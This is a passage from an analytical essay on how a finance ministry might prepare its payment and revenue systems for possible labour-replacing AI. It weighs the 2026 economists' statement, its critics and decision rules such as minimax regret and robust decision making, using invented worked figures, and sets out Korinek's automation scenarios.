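The comparison with defence contingency planning is better than the one with an asteroid, but it makes preparation look cheaper than it is. A contingency plan consists mostly of documents, exercises and staff time, and draws on armed forces that the country already keeps for other purposes. The finance ministry could draft an emergency law just as cheaply, but it has no standing payment system, and building one is the expensive part. Defence planners can also study past wars and attacks, whereas no country has ever lost most of its paid work to machines.

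Sarma and colleagues also set out the arguments for and against giving extra weight to early arrival. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, dangerous systems could operate without safeguards, regulation could be chaotic and a country could lose its competitive position. If governments prepared in the 2020s and it did not arrive until 2050, they would have paid early for technical staff, monitoring and ways of testing AI, all of which are useful anyway. On this view, preparing too little would do much more harm than preparing too much.

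However, money spent on a speculative event is not available for present problems. Premature regulation can discourage research, obstruct open-source developers and favour large companies that can afford to comply. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

The two sides have different policies in mind. Those who favour early preparation consider the cost of hiring experts and monitoring AI, while those who oppose it mostly consider the downsides of restricting AI. A finance ministry could accept both arguments and build its payment system without restricting AI companies. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend actions that would be valuable across many possible futures.

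They add that the asymmetry can "justify almost any level of precautionary spending", since someone can always point to a catastrophe that one more measure might avert. Planners can resist this by comparing the cost of each measure with the harm it would prevent, not with the harm of the whole catastrophe. If the first £10 billion pays for a system that would prevent most of the hardship, the next £10 billion can prevent only part of what remains. A planner who weighs each new expense against the full harm of mass unemployment will count the same benefit many times.

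### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, economists published a short statement of the argument, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

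In the four-sentence text, the signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and could bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They conclude that their own profession, governments and the technology industry "must act now" to study how such AI would affect the economy and to set up rules and institutions that would push it towards complementing human workers.

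They give no date beyond the ten-year horizon and, as The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* points out, name no specific measures. Axios attributes the broad agreement to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague".

The statement moves from "may" and "could" to "must", and the comments that accompanied it give the reasons. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, that they may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". These are the second and third premises. Michael Spence, one of the laureates, treated uncertainty about the size and timing of the effects as part of the reason for a broad effort.

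The signatures are some evidence that the possibility is credible, but they don't show how probable it is. Someone who gave radically more powerful AI a 5 per cent chance could sign a sentence with "may" in it. Some signatories are AI researchers, but most are better placed to judge what such AI would do to wages than whether anyone can build it. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the AI researchers who signed, went further than the statement and called a drastic transformation of the economy "highly plausible". The signatories also couldn't simply extrapolate from job losses so far. The Decoder noted at the time that no study had found a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole.

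The economist John Cochrane replied, "You must be kidding," and objected that the signatories were asking policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, a laureate who signed, answered the doubts about steering by arguing that the pursuit of AGI is in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that good AI therefore requires a change of direction.

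Cochrane and Acemoglu disagree about what kind of AI companies should build. The possibility of labour-replacing AI is a much weaker reason to change what companies build than to prepare for such AI. If it never arrives, a register of households would not have harmed AI developers, but a policy that steered them away from useful products would have. Cochrane's examples are therefore a better objection to part of the statement than to the ministry's payment system.

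### Why not prepare for everything?

The mere possibility of such AI is not enough reason to prepare for it. If it were, the ministry would also have to prepare for an alien landing, a volcanic eruption that ruined the world's harvests for three years, and every other disaster anyone could imagine, which it could not afford to do.

Defenders of the argument reply that the fourth premise requires a *credible* possibility, not just possibility in principle. Labour-replacing AI has evidence in its favour that the alien fleet lacks. Large companies are trying to build something close to it, and their systems have improved quickly. The researchers whom Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2037. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal note that even some of the most publicly sceptical AI researchers do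 not rule out AGI within this decade.

This reply answers the alien fleet example, but it gives the ministry no way to choose between labour-replacing AI, the eruption and a pandemic, all of which are credible and would do great harm. Planning by possibility does not require a date, but to compare these threats the ministry still needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is and how much good its money would do.

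A more extreme version of the objection is that if a disaster is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any expense, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss is still large. This is a serious difficulty for arguments about human extinction, in which some people treat the loss as practically unlimited. It is less of a problem for a finance ministry, because a payment system would prevent a terrible but finite loss, the hardship of people without incomes until the government finds another way to pay them. If the chance of labour-replacing AI were one in a million, the ministry could reasonably ignore it.

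### Who benefits from the attention?

Critics have long said that talk of very powerful AI distracts from the harm AI does today. In March 2023, more than 1,100 public figures signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported critics' worry that the outlook behind the letter diverted attention from language models' real problems. Salvaggio argues that AGI gives governments an excuse to put off decisions. Some people, for instance, accept rising energy use in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis. He also notes that labour unions have had little say in AGI's development, although most people agree that AGI is meant to transform labour.

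*AGI Hype*, a forum post, explains why companies might encourage the distraction. If lawmakers concentrate on ordinary AI and AGI never arrives, their rules may limit the industry's power. If they concentrate on AGI and it never arrives, companies profit from ordinary AI with few rules on matters such as copyright and transparency. If AGI does arrive, nobody can say how either policy would affect the companies. So a company that cares only about profit should want lawmakers to concentrate on AGI.

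People with a stake in AI companies helped promote the July statement. Fortune (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Buie-Moltz (2026) explains in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* that Korinek is on leave from his university to lead Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI. But he had already recommended starting a small basic income in his 2022 paper with Juelfs, when he had no such job to defend.

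The reasoning in *AGI Hype* also applies poorly to economic planning. A ministry preparing for the end of wages has to find revenue elsewhere, and the profits of AI companies are an obvious source. Company leaders do not always encourage such planning. The Decoder reports that on the weekend before the statement appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "pretty sure" that AI had so far created more jobs than it destroyed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had recently described automation as more of a productivity multiplier than a job killer.

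The people building the most advanced AI systems are openly trying to create AGI and expect to succeed within two to five years. Lazar and Pascal think that if the public ignores the project because companies exaggerate it, the public may lose its chance to influence the result.

The objection that preparation is a distraction is more convincing when it concerns time. A legislature can pass only so many laws in a year, and a bill about hypothetical machines may displace one about software that already rejects people's benefit claims unfairly. But some measures would help with both existing software and future AI. If the ministry learned to pay unemployment benefit within a week, that would immediately help a translator who lost her job to existing software. A commenter on *AGI Hype* similarly suggests that the best policies for AGI may be ones that start with current harms.

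### Rules that outlast their assumptions

Lawmakers who write rules for a technology that does not exist yet have to guess what it will be like, and laws are hard to change once people have organised their businesses around them. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, Dean Ball gives the example of SB 1047, the California bill he opposed in 2024. It would have identified dangerous models by setting thresholds for the computing power used to train them. Ball says these thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

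Some policymakers want proof of harm before they act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress opposed SB 1047 because it addressed future risks that nobody had observed. A government that applied this standard to jobs could never prepare for a wage collapse, because the first good evidence of one would be the collapse itself.

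Ball takes a middle position. He sometimes lets his own guess about when transformative systems will arrive influence his personal decisions. For public policy, which can affect millions of people, he sets a higher standard. He needs "meaningfully higher confidence" in a prediction before he will recommend a policy with real costs. (On these grounds he later supported a successor to the California bill.)

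In the meantime, he wants governments to take "no regrets" measures, which are useful given what current AI can do, whatever happens later. He helped conceive the US government's AI Action Plan on this principle, and some critics complained that it avoided hard choices. He also wants people to imagine the institutions that a world with transformative AI might need and lay the foundations for them now.

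A reader replied that caution also locks a government in, because by the time experts know which policies are wise, legislatures may no longer be able to pass them. Ball himself predicts that the politics of AI will become coarser and less connected to reality. This risk gives the finance ministry a good reason to pass the law behind its payment system while few people feel strongly about it. It is a weaker reason to fix the amounts, because those depend on what the machines can do and who owns them. Korinek and Juelfs's formula partly avoids this problem by tying payments to the share of national income that does not come from labour, so the amount would depend on later events.

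Ball's position leaves open how much confidence is enough. No-regrets measures are also harder to identify than they seem, since even a register of households costs money and some citizens will object to being on it.

### Resilience instead of prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would prepare without taking a view on labour-replacing AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI will probably spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did. They wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and to guard against catastrophic risks through resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. They thought drastic measures designed for superintelligent machines would do more harm than good if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

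In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor defended this approach in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were replying to someone who agreed that AI's economic effects had looked normal so far but thought that its use in cyberattacks or biological weapons justified "extraordinary" measures, such as limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the disadvantages of such measures, propose ways to become more resilient without them, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They consider the effort worthwhile partly because better policymaking would also help with every later technology.

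*AI as Normal Technology* concerns misuse more than employment. In a World Bank presentation of the same name, Narayanan summarised his and Kapoor's view of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same", and said the effects of AI would unfold over decades. He advised policymakers to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI through the economy. In the subtitle of a 2025 essay listed in *At a glance*, their guide to their own work, he and Kapoor also state that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

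If *AI as Normal Technology* is right about the speed, the third premise fails for most preparations, because a ministry has ample time to work on a payment system for six years if wages decline over 30. If it is wrong, resilience is still useful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls that paper's view of AI "deeply wrong" but says its policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

For the finance ministry, resilience would mean being able to pay any household quickly, whether it was hit by a recession, a pandemic or AI. Unemployment insurance copes with ordinary shocks because most people keep their jobs and pay for those who have lost theirs. If nearly everyone lost their wages, the ministry could still send payments, but the usual taxes could not fund them. To be resilient to that, it would have to prepare another source of revenue, and it would have no reason to do so on such a scale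 unless it thought labour-replacing AI was a credible prospect. Promoting diffusion could also leave it less time to prepare, because employers who already use AI widely could replace their workers sooner.

### How credible is credible enough?

How likely labour-replacing AI must be before the ministry acts depends on what the ministry is thinking of doing. Let C be the cost of a policy, b the benefit it brings whether or not such AI arrives, L the additional harm it prevents if the AI does arrive within the planning period, and p the chance of that. The policy is worth its cost if pL + b is greater than C, or in other words if:

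p > (C − b) / L

The figures below are invented, in billions of pounds, for a planning period that ends in 2045.

| Policy | Cost (C) | Benefit in any case (b) | Harm prevented if AI arrives (L) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of all households | 2 | 3 | 100 | None |
| System that can pay them all | 10 | 4 | 300 | 2% |
| Reserve to fund the first payments | 150 | 30 | 400 | 30% |
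| Strict limits on AI at work | 500 | 0 | 600 | 83% |

The register is a no-regret policy because its benefits exceed its cost even if labour-replacing AI never arrives. The limits on AI at work would be justified only if labour-replacing AI were nearly certain, because they would sacrifice a great deal of output if AI were never going to replace most workers. Ball's higher standard for costly policies follows from the same arithmetic. The arithmetic can also include his worry about rules that are hard to repeal. A planner can add the expected cost of being stuck with a bad rule to C, which raises how probable labour-replacing AI must be to justify the rule.

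Anna and Ben, the two invented forecasters, disagree sharply about whether labour-replacing AI will ever arrive. Anna gives it a 45 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2045, and Ben gives it 15 per cent. Yet both should build the register and the payment system and reject the limits on AI at work. The reserve is the only measure they disagree about.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to all such calculations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which says that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. That is a serious problem for the reserve, since nobody can show whether Anna or Ben is closer to the truth. It matters much less for the payment system, because the ministry only needs to judge that the chance is above 2 per cent. On these figures, an official who refused to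 build the system would have to be at least 98 per cent sure that labour-replacing AI will not arrive by 2045.

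## How can a plan weigh both the chance of arrival and its date?

On the invented figures above, the finance ministry should build its payment system if labour-replacing AI has more than a 2 per cent chance of arriving by 2045. That does not tell the ministry whether to start this year or in 2031. For that it needs to know how the chance builds up over time. Let p be the chance that such AI ever arrives, and F(t) the chance that it arrives by year t if it arrives at all. Then:

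chance of arrival by year t = p × F(t)

Planners by possibility mostly argue about p, and planners by date mostly argue about F. The ministry needs both.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of existing before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050. The overall chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. On the same condition, the panel gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, which become 20 and 60 per cent when multiplied by 0.8. The overall chance passes one half in about 2057, seven years after the conditional median, which is the date most people would quote.

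The multiplication is only rough, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95, 80 and 30 per cent chance of ever arriving and, in the same order, a 90, 20 and 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives about 86, 16 and 15 per cent, with a median of 16. A survey should therefore multiply each person's answers before taking the median. The panel's definition also allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so the ministry could not use the panel's figures to forecast wages even if the multiplication were exact.

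### When is it worth starting now?

Suppose a policy has a lead time of L years and prevents harm worth B if it is ready when labour-replacing AI arrives. (In the earlier test of credibility, L stood for the harm.) Starting a year earlier costs an extra c, because the ministry has to pay for staff and upkeep for one more year. Let T be the number of years from now until arrival. The ministry can start now or wait s years:

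| When AI arrives | Start now | Start in s years |
|---|---|---|
| Within L years | Not ready | Not ready |
| After L years but within L + s | Ready | Not ready |
| Later, or never | Ready | Ready |

Waiting makes a difference only in the middle row. It saves c × s for certain, and the expected loss is B × P(L < T ≤ L + s). If F now counts years from today, the ministry should start now when:

B × p × [F(L + s) − F(L)] > c × s

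This leaves out discounting and anything the ministry might learn while it waits.

Suppose F is 10 per cent at five years and 25 per cent at ten. A system takes five years to build and prevents £200 billion of harm. Each year of earlier start costs £1 billion, so waiting five years saves £5 billion. If AI arrives at all, there is a 15 per cent chance that it arrives between years five and ten, when the system would be ready only if building had started early.

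| Chance that AI ever arrives (p) | Expected loss from waiting | Saving from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £24 billion | £5 billion | Start now |
| 30% | £9 billion | £5 billion | Start now |
| 10% | £3 billion | £5 billion | Wait |

The two choices are equally good when p is one in six, so someone who thinks labour-replacing AI will probably never come can still have good reason to start now. Ben, who sees a 20 per cent chance that it ever arrives, would have good reason to do so if he accepted these values of F.

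A different scheme might take the ministry only one year to set up but cost £100 billion a year to run, such as regular payments to households that still have wages. If F rises evenly to 10 per cent over the first five years and p is 80 per cent, the chance of arrival in the second year is 1.6 per cent. With the same £200 billion of harm, waiting a year adds an expected loss of £3.2 billion but saves £100 billion in running costs. Starting now would be better only if the harm exceeded £6 trillion. An official using a single forecast should therefore start the slow, cheap system now and put off the quick, expensive scheme.

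The formula also gives no weight to arrival within the next L years, because a system that takes five years to set up cannot be ready for AI that arrives in three. A minister convinced that AI was three years away would need something faster. Toby Ord recommends hedging against early arrival in his essay for Forethought, and on this reasoning much of that hedge must be measures that work quickly.

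In reality, a system that opened late would still be worth something. Suppose the loss is £40 billion for each year without the system after AI arrives, instead of a single £200 billion, and the ministry keeps to its original timetable whatever happens. The expected losses from waiting are then £28 billion, £10.5 billion and £3.5 billion, so the decisions stay the same.

Discounting, which gives less weight to money the further in the future it is, slightly favours waiting, because the ministry would save money over the next five years but suffer the losses five to ten years from now. At 4 per cent a year, the saving is worth about £4.5 billion today, and the expected losses about £18 billion, £6.7 billion and £2.2 billion. The value of p at which the choices are equal rises from 17 to about 20 per cent.

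### What ten quiet years would show

Suppose the ministry starts work and ten years pass without labour-replacing AI. Officials will want to know whether this shows that it is never coming. If non-arrival is the only new evidence, the chance that it ever arrives becomes:

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

The top line is the chance that AI arrives after the quiet years, and the bottom line is the chance that it doesn't arrive during them. Imagine 100 possible worlds, in 80 of which labour-replacing AI eventually arrives. If F is 25 per cent, it arrives within ten years in 20 of those 80. A quiet decade rules out those 20, leaving 60 worlds where AI comes later and 20 where it never comes, so the chance that it will still arrive is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. If F is 90 per cent, a quiet decade rules out 72 worlds, leaving 8 where AI comes later and 20 where it never comes, so the chance is 8 out of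 28, or about 29 per cent.

So ten years without labour-replacing AI should hardly change the forecast of someone who expected a long wait, but should greatly change the forecast of someone who was confident it would arrive early. Anna and Ben both had a conditional median of 2035. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, Anna's estimate of the chance that it ever will falls from 60 to 43 per cent, and Ben's falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

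A fall in p does not always mean that the ministry can relax. On the panel's figures, 13 years without AGI would reduce the chance that it ever arrives from 80 to 75 per cent by 2039. But the chance of arrival in the next 11 years would then be 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the previous 13. If AGI had still not arrived by 2065, the chance of its arriving before 2100 would be 50 per cent.

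Officials would also have other evidence by then. If robots had learned to do most building work over the decade, officials should raise p, even if nurses and judges still had jobs. If progress had stopped, they should lower p by more than the formula does.

### Waiting to learn

The rule for starting now assumes that the ministry will eventually build the system, so waiting only postpones the cost. But a ministry that waits might learn that it does not need the system, and save the whole cost. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND book on planning decades ahead, mentions real options analysis, a method for valuing this kind of flexibility. Firms use it when deciding whether to invest in factories or research. It adapts tools first developed to price financial options, such as the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The holder can wait to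 see whether the share is worth buying.

Suppose a project costs £40 billion, which the ministry could not get back, and would save £100 billion if labour-replacing AI came. The chance of that is 50 per cent. If the ministry commits now, it gains 0.5 × 100 − 40, or £10 billion on average. If it waits two years, there is a 5 per cent chance that AI comes too soon for the delayed project, which leaves a 45 per cent chance that it comes later:

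- If the ministry learns nothing in the two years and builds anyway, it gains 0.45 × 100 − 40, or £5 billion. It should have started at once.
- If it learns for certain whether AI is coming, it builds only when the project will be useful, and gains 0.45 × (100 − 40), or £27 billion. Waiting is worth £17 billion more than committing now.

Real evidence would fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the ministry waits for a sign that is equally reliable whether or not AI is coming, and builds only if the sign is positive. Waiting is then better if the sign is right more than about 64 per cent of the time.

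A great deal of evidence could arrive without being even that reliable, although the standard sounds easy to meet. Analysts who price share options can watch the share price every day, whereas the ministry has no comparable record of the chance of labour-replacing AI. Sarma and colleagues, like Ord, think that waiting for experts to agree is not viable. Lempert and colleagues add that uncertainty sometimes grows as people learn more, because new information makes them question what they thought they knew. They also warn that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, hoping that the problem will go away or become someone else's responsibility.

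Flexibility can also be a reason to act early. A ministry without a working payment system will not be able to use one for the next five years. Starting early is a little like buying an option, because the ministry can later choose whether to use the system. Waiting is valuable mainly for large commitments that the ministry could not reverse.

### Choosing without probabilities

All these calculations need a value for p, and some officials will refuse to give one. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that does without it. *Regret* is the difference between the result of an action and the best result that any available action could have achieved in the same circumstances. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) writes the regret of action c in state s as:

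max w(d, s) − w(c, s)

Here w is the resulting welfare, and the maximum is over every available action d. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose labour-replacing AI may come soon, late or never. Preparing costs £20 billion and prevents all the harm. Being unprepared costs £200 billion if AI comes soon, £60 billion if it comes late and nothing if it never comes. In billions of pounds:

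| | Soon | Late | Never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if prepared | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| Cost if unprepared | 200 | 60 | 0 | |
| Regret if prepared | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Regret if unprepared | 180 | 40 | 0 | 180 |

The ministry should prepare, because if it does, the most it can regret is wasting £20 billion. But if preparing costs £150 billion, the regrets in £ billions are 0, 90 and 150 from preparing and 50, 0 and 0 from staying unprepared, so the ministry should stay unprepared.

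People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, a more pessimistic rule based only on the worst result of each action. Under maximin, the ministry would prepare even at a cost of £150 billion, because the worst result of not preparing would cost £200 billion. Minimax regret also accounts for the ministry's loss if the money spent on preparing turned out to be wasted.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) suggests that minimax regret may match how people often decide when they have little information or analysis. In 2021, the economists Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio used the rule to choose among climate policies when nobody knows which of six climate models is right. Their 2022 paper, *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, treated the discount rate as uncertain too, and found that the rule pointed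 to a relatively low rate of 2 per cent a year.

The rule doesn't require a probability, but on the figures above it leads to the same decision as one particular set of probabilities. The ministry prepares if the cost is below £100 billion, which is exactly what it would do if it gave early arrival and "never" a 50 per cent chance each and minimised its expected cost. An official who put the chances at 10 per cent for early arrival, 30 per cent for late arrival and 60 per cent for never would pay no more than £38 billion. If she has good reasons for those probabilities, following the rule means ignoring useful information.

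A more technical criticism is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* traces this criticism to the reception of Savage's original paper. Suppose preparing still costs £150 billion, and someone proposes that the government buy the leading AI companies. The net cost would be £10 billion if AI came soon, because the government would receive the profits, but £400 billion otherwise.

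| | Cost if soon | Cost if late | Cost if never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Stay unprepared | 200 | 60 | 0 | 190 |
| Buy the companies | 10 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Buying the companies is the worst choice under the rule. But because buying would turn out well if AI comes soon, it makes staying unprepared look worse by comparison, and the ministry switches to preparing. An adviser who wanted the ministry to prepare could bring this about by proposing a purchase she knew it would reject.

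The list of states matters just as much. If officials add an abrupt arrival that would cost an unprepared country £400 billion, the largest regret from being unprepared rises to £250 billion, and the ministry again spends £150 billion on preparing, however unlikely that arrival is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the climate work, since nobody has reason to think that any of the six models is correct. It discusses a residual state for whatever the list omits. The ministry could add such a state too, but would still have to decide how bad it might be.

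Lempert and colleagues report another problem, which Savage himself described. When a group uses the rule, a view has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do.

### Looking for a plan that rarely fails badly

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making partly to deal with these weaknesses. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are or how to value them. Planners use it to look for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best plan under one forecast. They judge how well a plan does by the standards of the different people involved.

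Decision-makers first list what they can do, what they cannot control, how they will judge the results and how these might be connected. A computer then works out how each plan would perform in hundreds to millions of combinations. Analysts propose a plan that seems robust, use the computer to search for futures where it fails, then change the plan and search again. The resulting plans usually adapt as new information arrives. Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century and found that no fixed strategy they tested was robust.

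The method can also use probabilities, as long as planners don't rely on a single set of them. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how much the assumed probabilities would have to differ to change the conclusion. For the five-year payment system, p would have to fall below one in six.

A finance ministry could go further by varying several figures at once. Suppose it keeps the saving from a five-year wait at £5 billion but tries three values for each of the other figures:

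- a 10, 30 or 80 per cent chance that labour-replacing AI ever arrives;
- a 5, 15 or 30 per cent chance that, if it does, it comes in the five years when only an early start would be ready;
- £100 billion, £200 billion or £400 billion of harm that the system would prevent.

This gives 27 combinations, and starting now is better in 17 of them, by as much as £91 billion. Waiting is better in the other ten, but never by more than £4.5 billion, so starting now looks robust. In six of those ten, the chance of AI ever arriving is only 10 per cent. In the other four, the harm is £100 billion or the chance of arrival in the decisive five years is 5 per cent, or both.

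The figure of 17 out of 27 depends entirely on which values the ministry chose to try, so it is not a probability. All 27 combinations also assume that the ministry knows what the system costs. If waiting five years saved £50 billion, starting now would be better in only one of the 27. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most vulnerable when the futures are not varied enough, and that there are no widely accepted standards for judging whether they are varied enough.

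Lempert and colleagues also accept that "reasonably well" depends on judgement. Someone willing to risk everything for a fortune may care more about a few futures with enormous gains than about avoiding failure in the rest. A finance ministry is more likely to want insurance, but ministers may still disagree about how much to pay for it. Lempert and colleagues want them to finish the exercise knowing which futures they have chosen to treat as unimportant. A minister who puts off the payment system to save £5 billion would at least have seen the combinations in which the delay costs far more.

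## Which economic policies make sense whether such AI comes soon, late or never?

A finance ministry needs scenarios to test whether a plan would hold up in many futures. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, offers economic policymakers three such scenarios. It uses "AGI" to mean AI that can perform all human work tasks, which is very close to labour-replacing AI.

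| Scenario | What happens to work |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | AI automates some mental work, and the people it displaces move into new jobs that are on average more productive |
| AGI in 20 years (about 2043) | AI improves gradually until it can do all human work |
| AGI in five years (about 2028) | The same, four times as fast |

Korinek was highly uncertain which of these scenarios would happen, but he gave each more than a 10 per cent chance. He wanted governments to check how their taxes, benefits and financial rules would cope with all three, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a crash. None of the scenarios has such AI arriving in, say, 2080, though in that case the economy might look like business as usual for decades.

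### A ceiling on complexity

The wages and output in each scenario come from a model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh. The model divides all work into small tasks, ranked by complexity. Machines can do every task up to a certain level, which rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The economy needs some of every task, so a shortage of one kind holds back the rest.

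A stripped-down version shows what this does to wages. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines, L the number of workers and A the general level of technology. As long as machines are plentiful enough that nobody gives a machine's task to a person, output is:

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

(The squares reflect one particular assumption about how hard it is to substitute one task for another.) The wage is the extra output from one more worker. Once machines can do every task, a worker adds exactly as much as one more machine, so output becomes A(K + L) and the wage is A. With A and L both set to 1, the results are:

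| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 16 | 17 | 1 |

Automation raises the wage at first, because machines take over part of the work and people become the scarce input in the rest. But if machines can do 80 per cent of tasks and nobody builds more of them, workers crowd into the remaining 20 per cent and the wage falls to 1. Building 12 more machines raises it to 6.25. At full automation no task needs a person, so the wage drops back to 1, even though output is higher than ever.

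The long-run wage therefore depends on whether machines ever reach the bottom row. If there is a ceiling on how complex a task people can do, machines that keep improving will eventually reach that ceiling. If there is no ceiling, and enough very complex tasks exist, some work always remains for people and wages can rise forever. But if the hardest tasks are too rare, automation can advance faster than machines are built, as in the third row, and wages can fall even though machines never become able to do everything.

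Korinek gives one argument against a ceiling on the complexity of human work and one for it. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have moved to more complex work whenever machines took over simpler work, which suggests that there is no ceiling. But the brain is finite and processes information at a limited speed, which suggests that there is one. We would also expect two centuries without reaching a ceiling if the ceiling were high, which weakens the historical argument. The biological argument is incomplete because employers mostly buy the work of organised groups, which can do things too complex for any one member.

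The collapse in wages is also relative. The final wage equals A, so if AI sped up research enough to raise A tenfold, people would earn 10, more than any other wage in the table. They would still receive a tiny share of the economy's income.

### What the date changes

The five-year and 20-year scenarios both end with very high output and very low wages, but the date affects who loses work before retirement. Take an accountant who is 45 and earns £40,000 a year. If machines can do her job in 20 years, she retires on a full pension at about the time it disappears. If they can do it in five, she loses 15 years of pay, or £600,000, along with the pension contributions. If such AI ever comes, the tax and benefit system will have to support people without wages, and how many of them have savings will depend on when it comes.

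In Korinek and Suh's results, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, so a ministry could not tell from healthy pay growth which scenario it was in. Korinek cautions that the model assumes an efficient economy in which workers earn competitive wages. In practice, he warns, regulation, disorganised firms and chip shortages could delay AGI's spread, which would only postpone the long-run outcome. "Nostalgic" jobs could also keep up demand for people indefinitely, and enough of them would change that outcome.

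Later work mostly agrees about the eventual outcome if labour-replacing machines are built. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) makes the same argument with three production functions. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and wages stayed near subsistence. Since then, labour has been scarce, and its average return has risen about twentyfold. After AGI, output would be A × F(K, L + M), where M stands for AI and robots and K for other capital. Adding M to L assumes that machines can replace people perfectly, so the model restates the earlier result and is not independent evidence for it. Korinek also expects robots that can do any human task to take longer than five years, which makes his fastest scenario more plausible for office work such as accounting than for manual work such as roofing.

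Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give a different account of the route in *The Economics of Intelligence*. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, tries to explain why AI agents have improved exponentially while the wider economy seems almost unchanged. He argues that this is partly because economists have looked at single agents, whereas firms compete as organisations. On this view, the economy changes only when agents are competent at individual skills and can also work together, and most benchmarks do not yet track the second ability. Imas also expects the effects to appear in wages before employment. If he is right, a benefit that pays only people who have lost their jobs would miss the early damage.

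The most detailed recent work on public finances considers much smaller changes. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe four 30-year scenarios for the United States and decline to give probabilities for them. In the most severe, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. They call this major job displacement, but 94 per cent of the workforce would still earn taxable wages. A ministry that tested its plans against only these scenarios would not know whether they would work in Korinek's.

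Their mildest scenario can stand in for a future in which labour-replacing AI never comes. AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, and everyone's income rises in proportion. Official projections have US federal debt growing from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent three decades later, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that the faster growth would cut the final figure by 39 points. But 30 of those points depend on public spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because existing pensions rise with prices rather than wages. American governments have not usually let most kinds of spending shrink relative to the economy, so some of the gain may not materialise. The ministry should not count on growth from ordinary AI to pay for its preparations.

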